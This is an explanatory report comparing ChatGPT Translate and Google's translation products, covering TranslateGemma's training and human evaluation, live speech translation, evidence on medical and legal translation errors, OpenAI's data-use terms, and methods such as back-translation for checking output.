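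The models come in three sizes, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns). Google's announcement for the general public, *TranslateGemma*, recommends the smallest for phones, the middle size for laptops and the largest for a single data-center chip. Few people will install a model to translate an email, but a developer could use one to build an offline translator.

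All three began as the general-purpose Gemma 3 and went through two more stages of training. In the first, they learned from good translations, most of them produced by Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each language pair, the researchers had Gemini translate a million passages twice, once by always choosing the most probable next token and once with some randomness. They scored both versions with an automatic metric and kept the passages where the random version did much better, since more attempts were most likely to improve the translation there. Gemini then translated each of these passages 128 times, and the researchers used the metric to pick the best results, up to 10,000 for each language pair.

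For languages with less data, the researchers used human translations instead. Instructions unrelated to translation made up 30% of the training material, so that the models could still follow other requests.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, five automatic scorers rewarded the model for good translations. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, one predicts the score a person would give, another marks individual errors as an MQM judge would, and a third measures overlap with the Gemini translations. The fourth penalizes wording that a native speaker wouldn't use, and the fifth checks general abilities such as reasoning.

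Training of this kind can make automatic scores misleading, as with Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25, so the human evaluation of TranslateGemma is more informative. Professional translators used MQM to mark errors in news, social media posts and fiction from WMT25, in passages of up to 12 sentences. The same translator judged all three models' versions of a document, so no version had a stricter judge than the others. The table shows the average penalty, where lower is better.

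| Language pair | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| English to German | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| English to Marathi | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| English to Korean | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| English to Swahili | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| English to Chinese | 6.3 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| English to Serbian | 8.7 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
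| Czech to German | 10.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| Japanese to English | 13.4 | 15.7 | 11.6 |

The largest TranslateGemma model did better than Gemma 3 of the same size in seven of the ten language pairs, and the two models translated into German about equally well. The special training made the model worse at translating Japanese into English. Finkelstein and colleagues traced this to mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common. Japanese names are hard for any translator because the same characters can have several readings. The woman's name 裕子, for example, can be Yuko or Hiroko. Mistranslated names are a more serious weakness than clumsy wording because a reader who knows no Japanese can't see that a news story has the wrong name.

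The table also casts doubt on the main claim in Google's announcement, that the 12B model outperforms the much larger Gemma 3 27B. The 12B model did better on MetricX, an automatic metric, scoring 3.60 to Gemma's 4.04 (lower is better here too), but a version of MetricX was one of the five scorers used in its training. Human judges rated the 12B model worse than Gemma 3 27B in seven language pairs, the same in one and better in two, one of them by only 0.1. The smaller model is still impressive for one that runs on a laptop, but on this evidence it doesn't translate better than the larger one.

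The evaluation compared TranslateGemma only with Gemma 3, so it can't show how either model compares with ChatGPT. On the Last Translation Benchmark, TranslateGemma did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol but better than Google Translate.

### Was the February update a response to OpenAI?

The Google update that most resembles OpenAI's page came on February 26, 2026, six weeks after reporters found ChatGPT Translate. Sheets (2026), a product manager at Google, introduced a feature that offers several translations of a phrase, with tips on when and why to use each one. Someone who enters "It's raining cats and dogs" can choose the translation that suits the conversation, tap "understand" for an overview of the differences, or tap "ask" to ask a question, such as how people say it in a particular country. The feature launched in the phone apps in the United States and India, and Google promised a web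 version soon.

Both companies were now offering help with tone. With OpenAI's presets, the user asks for a version suited to a particular reader, such as a business contact, and gets a whole new text. Google's feature shows alternatives for a phrase and lets the user choose. OpenAI's approach suits a long email, where comparing alternatives for every sentence would be tedious. Google's is better for someone who doesn't know what to ask for. An English speaker who has never heard of "du" and "Sie", the informal and formal German words for "you", won't request the informal one but might pick it from a list with a short explanation.

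The timing fits the idea that Google may have been reacting to OpenAI, but Sheets doesn't mention OpenAI, and Google had its own reason to build the feature. It had already brought Gemini into Translate in December to improve idioms, and a language model that can produce one good translation of an idiom can easily produce three and explain them. OpenAI's launch could also have affected only the feature's release date or publicity. Only evidence from inside Google, such as a planning document or an account from someone who worked on the feature, could show that it was a response.

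Most of Google's later updates that year concerned speech. The main exception was a redesign of the Android app, which changed the layout, including the bar at the bottom of the screen. Rao (2026), in *Google Translate's massive redesign is rolling out now*, found it on some of Android Authority's phones on October 16, three months after the site first spotted an early version. The redesign had not yet reached every phone.

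### Live translation of speech

ChatGPT Translate had no live conversation mode in January, so a comparison of live speech has to use OpenAI's other products.

The main difficulty is deciding when to start talking. In the German sentence "Ich habe den Vertrag gestern nicht unterschrieben" ("I didn't sign the contract yesterday"), the word for "signed" comes last. Until then, a listener can't tell whether the speaker didn't sign, read or send the contract. English needs the verb much earlier, so an interpreter can either wait for the end of the sentence and fall behind, or guess "sign" and risk being wrong. A website such as ChatGPT Translate can correct a wrong guess on the screen while the visitor types, but correcting speech takes more time because the listener has already heard the wrong word.

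At 150 words a minute, a normal speaking speed, a three-second delay gives the system seven or eight words. That is just enough for the seven-word sentence about the contract. But a German speaker can easily put 20 words before the verb, which would take eight seconds to say.

Older systems avoided the problem by waiting until the speaker stopped. This gave them all the context they needed, but each person had to sit through a pause and then the translation, so a conversation took about twice as long. In 2026, OpenAI and Google both released systems that translate while the speaker is still talking.

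OpenAI's model came first. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-Translate on May 7. It translates speech from more than 70 languages into 13. OpenAI sells it to developers for use in their own products, at $0.034 a minute. Deutsche Telekom was testing it for conversations with customers in different languages, and the video company Vimeo showed it translating a product video as the video played.

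The limit of 13 output languages matters more for a conversation than for a video. A company can broadcast a talk given in any of 70 languages to audiences who understand one of the 13. In a conversation, each person needs to hear their own language, so both languages must be among the 13, which allows at most 78 pairs (13 × 12 ÷ 2). A system with 70 languages for both input and output would allow 2,415.

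The announcement's only accuracy measurement comes from a customer. Prateek Sachan, chief technology officer of BolnaAI, which builds voice AI for India, reported that OpenAI's model had word error rates 12.5% lower in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu than any other model the company had tested. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. If "12.5% lower" is a relative figure, as it usually is, OpenAI's model would make 14 errors per 100 words where a rival made 16.

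This suggests that the model recognizes speech in Indian languages well, which is the first step in translating speech. It doesn't measure translation quality, because a system can transcribe every Tamil word correctly and still translate the sentence badly. Sachan doesn't name the other models in the quotation, but they almost certainly didn't include Google's main competitor, which became available a month later.

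ChatGPT users got live translation on July 8, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced new models for ChatGPT Voice, the chatbot's spoken mode. The original Voice used three models in a row, one to transcribe the user's speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. Its successor used a single model but still waited for silence before speaking, so it sometimes interrupted people who had only paused to think. GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time. Many times a second, it decides whether to talk, wait or keep listening, the same decision an interpreter has to make.

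OpenAI mentions translation only as one thing that GPT-Live can do. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that people strongly preferred GPT-Live to the previous voice mode in conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, but gives no score for translation. OpenAI tuned GPT-Live for some of ChatGPT's most popular languages and warned of foreign accents and gaps in fluency in other languages. An update on October 15 made the accents more natural and added voices for six languages or varieties, including Hindi, Korean and Mexican Spanish.

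Usage limits depend on the subscription. Since September, OpenAI has allowed up to three hours a day on the Plus plan, which is enough for short exchanges such as ordering dinner but could run out during a day of meetings. The cheaper Go plan has the same limit but a smaller model. Developers have been able to use GPT-Live-1 since September 10, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

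### Google's live translation

Google announced its own system on June 9 (PPC Land, 2026). Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes a model that detects more than 70 languages and stays "just a few seconds behind the speaker." Google presents the model as a compromise between waiting for more context and keeping up with the speaker.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) uses two measures of delay. The first is the time from the speaker's first word to the first translated word. A system could do well on this measure by starting quickly, even if it then fell far behind. The second matches each word with its translation and averages the delay over all of them. This average depends on grammar as well as speed. In the sentence about the contract, "gestern" comes in the middle but "yesterday" comes at the end, so even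 a perfect interpreter would show a delay on that word. Delays are therefore easiest to compare when two systems translate the same recordings between the same languages. The June card defines both measures but doesn't give results for either.

According to the card, the translated voice could change after a long pause or switch gender, and the model could get stuck on one voice when several people were talking quickly. It could also misidentify the language when people had foreign accents, spoke similar languages or switched rapidly between two. Many of the people who most need an interpreter speak in these ways. By late August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) no longer listed the change of gender, which suggests Google had fixed or reduced it, but it still listed the other problems.

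Google's system imitates the speaker's intonation, pace and pitch, which helps listeners tell who is talking. GPT-Live uses a fixed set of voices, and OpenAI has added safeguards to stop it from imitating real people. The fixed voices could make the translation harder to follow in a conversation among several people.

The biggest practical difference is where people find these features. Google put live translation into the free Translate app on Android and iPhones, where it works with any headphones. It also gave Android users a "listening mode," in which they hold the phone to their ear as if on a call. *Google's got two big new upgrades for Translate on Android and iOS* (Schenck, 2026) reported on September 2 that this mode was coming to iPhones. On Android, live translation could now continue while the user switched to another app, for example to check a hotel booking. ChatGPT Voice could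 already run in the background. Google had also begun adding live translation to Gemini Live, the spoken mode of its chatbot. *Gemini Live's latest upgrade makes talking across languages easier* (Keverenge, 2026) described a test from Hindi into English with on-screen captions.

For a conversation with a stranger abroad, Google Translate is the easier choice because it was built for the task and Google lists the languages it covers. ChatGPT Voice may be more useful when the user also wants advice, such as whether a shopkeeper's offer is good. The announcements don't show which translates more accurately. OpenAI quotes a customer's transcription test, and Google quotes praise from companies that tried its model.

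### Professional platforms and the evidence on switching

In January, Slator judged that ChatGPT Translate posed no immediate threat to the established translation platforms that businesses use. OpenAI's page served one person at a time and had no visible way for a team to manage work, control access or connect other software. A manufacturer with a 300-page manual in 12 languages needs to keep its terms consistent, record who approved each version and update only the pages that change. ChatGPT Translate doesn't help much with these tasks, however good its translations are. Slator expected it to have a bigger effect on customers' expectations, since people who can discuss a translation with ChatGPT may start to want the same elsewhere.

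At least one of those platforms, Smartling, has since become an OpenAI partner, according to The Datatech Times' *Smartling joins OpenAI Select Network and launches ChatGPT plugin* (2026), published in September. Smartling provides translation software to companies, and its plugin lets business teams translate and manage their translation work inside ChatGPT. This fits Slator's judgment, because Smartling is supplying the kind of workflow tools that OpenAI's page lacked. But Smartling now depends partly on a company that offers translation itself, and the partnership could become strained if OpenAI builds those tools into ChatGPT.

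The published figures don't show whether ordinary users switched. In June, Google said it translates more than a trillion words a month across all its products. In 2016, it reported more than 100 billion words a day, or about 3 trillion a month. "More than a trillion" could also mean 3 trillion or 5 trillion, and Google may have counted differently, so this isn't evidence of a decline.

OpenAI's closest figure is that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and dictation. That figure, published in July, counts all uses of those features, not only translation. The earlier finding that translation made up 4.5% of ChatGPT messages covers translation specifically, but it predates the translation page. Some of the people who sent those messages may have stopped using Google Translate long before January 2026.

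Monthly visits to both services before and after the launch would be more useful, and a survey that followed the same people over that period would be even better. More visits to OpenAI's page wouldn't necessarily mean fewer visits to Google Translate, since someone might use ChatGPT to write a polite email to a landlord and still use Google Translate to read road signs.

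## When is it risky to rely on ChatGPT Translate?

Relying on a translation is much riskier when a mistake could be dangerous or expensive and nobody is likely to notice it. A mistake on a translated menu may lead to a disappointing lunch, but the diner soon finds out.

When someone writes to a neighbor through ChatGPT Translate, often neither of them can read both languages, so neither can check the translation against the original. The neighbor can judge only whether the translation makes sense, and language models rarely write text that doesn't, so serious errors can go unnoticed. For example, the medicine label "Do not give this medicine to children under 12" translates into Spanish as "No dé este medicamento a niños menores de 12 años." If the translation left out "No," the sentence would still be natural Spanish, but it would tell parents to give the medicine to young children. A dose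 mistranslated as 15 ml instead of 5 ml would look just as normal.

That example is invented, but *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) reports real ones from a children's hospital in Seattle. In one translation, the "changes in sensation" families should expect after surgery became "changes in poetry", which a puzzled parent could ask about. Another translation kept the sentence "I do not feel good" from an asthma plan but left out the instruction to take rescue medication. A parent would have no reason to suspect this omission, which received the worst rating on the study's scale, harm to the patient.

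### How often do medical translations contain harmful errors?

Martos and colleagues split 34 sets of discharge instructions, which tell families how to care for a child at home, into 148 sections. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated the sections into four languages. Other professionals then scored both versions without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of sections with an error that could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

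| Language | Microsoft's translator | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

Microsoft's translator is a neural machine translation system, not a large language model, so these aren't error rates for ChatGPT. The hospital had considered a language model too, but its language staff preferred the neural system in a small trial, and its informatics leaders worried that a language model would make things up. Still, the results show that a tool that translates well into Spanish may not translate well into Somali. Professionals also made serious mistakes. Most instructions had several sections, any of which could contain an error, and 59% of the professionals' Chinese versions had at least one serious error, compared with 88% of the machine's.

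*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the public September 2024 version of ChatGPT with Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. Each tool translated four short sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, and a medical translator for each language scored the results. ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79 out of 5, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The only clear difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19. The translators found potentially harmful errors from both Copilot and Google Translate, some in medical abbreviations, but none from ChatGPT.

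That is encouraging, but it is based on only 12 translations. If one in ten of ChatGPT's translations contained a harmful error, there would still be a 28% chance that a sample of 12 had none.

A larger study, *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-5.1, a model much closer in age to the translation page. GPT-5.1 and three rival models translated 22 medical documents into eight languages, then translated their own work back into English. Software, not human judges, measured how close the result was in meaning to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.957. Across the four models, Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Spanish 0.954, although a 2024 study that the researchers cite found significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish.

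The researchers conclude that such models preserve medical meaning, but their method can't show how often the models make dangerous mistakes, because one missing "not" may hardly change the similarity score of a whole document. Professional translations scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on the same test, lower than GPT-5.1's, but that probably doesn't mean they were worse. When translated back into English, a sentence that a translator rephrased to sound natural will be worded differently, while a stiff, literal translation may come back almost unchanged.

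*Labadain-MedQA* (De Jesus and Nunes, November 2026) studied Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste with little digital text. It compared a professional's translations of 50 medical questions and their answers with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two Tetun-speaking health professionals rated the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing which were human. The human translations averaged 4.53 for medical accuracy and 4.33 for fluency, while Gemini's averaged 4.18 and 3.86.

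Gemini and the human translator both did well, but the human did better on both counts. Gemini also had more help than most users would give it. Its prompt included ten sample translations, a second prompt had it correct the spelling, and the researchers refined both prompts after inspecting early results. A plain request might do worse, while a newer model might do better. The averages also don't show how many translations contained a dangerous error, which matters more to a patient than a difference of 0.35 points.

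The best evidence that a language model can match professionals comes from Spanish. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet produced clinically acceptable translations, though reviewers flagged one case for regional differences in vocabulary. The study didn't compare these with human translations, but it cites a study of 20 pediatric cases in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and interpreters produced translations of comparable quality. Twenty cases are too few to rule out rare but serious errors, and Spanish is one of the languages with the most training data.

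### Legal texts

There is less evidence about legal translation. *Large language models "ad referendum"* compared two language models with Google Translate in four language pairs. Google Translate generally scored higher on automatic metrics, but professional translators rated the language models, especially GPT-4, as comparable or slightly better. These ratings of adequacy and fluency don't measure how many errors would change someone's rights.

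In a legal text, a very small translation error can change a deadline. Suppose a tenant has 14 days to appeal "from receipt of this letter," but the translation says "from the date of this letter." Both are normal legal phrases. If the letter took five days to arrive, a tenant who trusts the translation will think there are only nine days left. The opposite mistake would be worse, because the tenant could miss the deadline.

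Human linguists at Minnesota's state translation office correct ChatGPT's first drafts, according to a success story on OpenAI Academy, OpenAI's training site. The office handles 400 to 600 requests a month, mostly in Spanish, Hmong and Somali, and estimates that it saves the state at least $120,000 a month. It puts the accuracy of the Somali drafts at 94% to 95%, up from about 90%. The account doesn't define accuracy, so these figures can't be compared with the Seattle results.

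### What does OpenAI advise?

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require people to check output before they use or share it, "including using human review as appropriate," and warn them not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI's *Service terms*, last updated in November 2026, add that the company doesn't intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Neither document explains when a text needs a human translator.

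That leaves the decision to users, many of whom can't check the output because they don't know the language. The advice is also somewhat inconsistent with the translation page, which Slator found promoted the tool for wording where safety matters.

US law requires human review of machine-translated medical documents when accuracy is essential, the language is complex or technical, or the text is critical to a patient's rights or access to care, according to Martos and colleagues. Discharge instructions would usually meet at least one of these conditions.

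For a patient who pastes their own instructions into ChatGPT, the alternative may be no translation at all. In their emergency department study, Wu and colleagues cite research in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Martos and colleagues report that professional translations commonly take several days, too long for someone who needs to know tonight how much medicine to take. An imperfect translation can still help, for example by showing the patient which points to confirm by phone with a nurse or pharmacist.

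### What happens to pasted text?

Pasting a letter into ChatGPT Translate sends it to OpenAI. The Terms of Use don't name the translation page, but they almost certainly apply to it because they cover ChatGPT and associated websites. The Service terms have sections on features such as voice conversations and GPTs, but none on translation. The table therefore shows the general ChatGPT rules from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

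| Type of use | May OpenAI train on the text by default? | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed out | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" in Settings; the choice applies only in that browser |
| Personal account (Free, Plus or Pro) | Yes | Turn off the same setting; the choice applies on all devices |
| Temporary chat | No | Nothing further is needed, though OpenAI may keep the chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes |
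| Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspace | No | Follow the organization's own rules on privacy and storage |

OpenAI doesn't say whether the signed-out setting also covers the two-box translation page. A temporary chat in ordinary ChatGPT is safer for private text, because OpenAI says it doesn't train on those chats.

Opting out of training applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI may still train on a whole conversation if someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a translation in it. Authorized staff and contractors may also read content to investigate abuse, fix problems or deal with legal matters. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information "that you would not want reviewed or used." It removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated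 them from the person's identity or must keep them for security or legal reasons.

Signing out doesn't make a user anonymous. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* lists the internet address and approximate location among the data it collects, and a pasted letter often contains names and a home address. The Terms of Use also require users to have all the permissions they need for the text they enter, so an employee who pastes a client's contract into the free page could break OpenAI's rules as well as a confidentiality agreement. A company account is better for this because OpenAI promises in its *Business terms* not to use customers' content to improve its services. Another option is Google Translate's phone app, which can translate offline.

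### Do the usual checks work?

The easiest check is to translate the result back into the original language. The medicine label would come back as "Give this medicine to children under 12," and the missing "not" would be obvious. This check should also reveal a wrong dose or a missing instruction. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites a study of physicians in which translating back revealed critical errors.

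But some errors don't show up when the text is translated back into English. A wrong choice between the German "du" and "Sie" disappears because both become "you." If "crane," meaning the bird, is translated into Spanish as "grúa," the machine, it will still come back as "crane." Translating back can also raise false alarms, because a good translation of an idiom may return in different words.

Translating the text back works best in a new chat or on the two-box page, because the original chat still contains the source text and the model may simply repeat it. Using a different company's model seems to matter less. Anyaegbuna and colleagues compared back-translations by the same model and by a different one 1,550 times, and the average similarity score differed by less than 0.001. That score could easily miss a single wrong word, though, so a different model might still catch a few more mistakes.

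A second translation system can help find isolated errors. If ChatGPT drops a "not," Google Translate will probably keep it. Someone who can't read either translation can translate both back into English and compare the results. Any difference is a reason to ask for help, but it doesn't show which version is right.

Agreement between systems is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because they can make the same mistake, as three of them did with the Czech nurses. In Zainaldin and colleagues' study of ancient Greek medicine, all three models failed badly on the passages with the highest proportion of rare terms. The four models that Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested produced very similar translations, with an average similarity of 0.946. Those translations may all have been right, but models trained on much of the same web text are also likely to share some errors.

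The best check is a bilingual reader who sees both texts. Someone who sees only the translation would notice "changes in poetry" but not the missing asthma instruction. Even with both texts, a fluent speaker may not know a medical or legal term, and someone who doesn't know the situation can't tell which kind of crane is meant. Expert reviewers can also disagree. In the Tetun study, the two health professionals agreed less about the accuracy of Gemini's translations than about the accuracy of the human ones. It helps to tell the reader who the text is for and ask them to check every number, date, name and "not" against the original.

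Human correction can greatly improve ChatGPT's translations. *Comparing ChatGPT-4 and Human Translation of an Outcome Questionnaire* reports a randomized, blinded trial in which almost all participants preferred the human translation of a medical questionnaire to ChatGPT-4's first version. The human translation also scored higher on every measure. After people reviewed and corrected ChatGPT's version, the scores did not differ significantly, and only half of the participants preferred the human translation.
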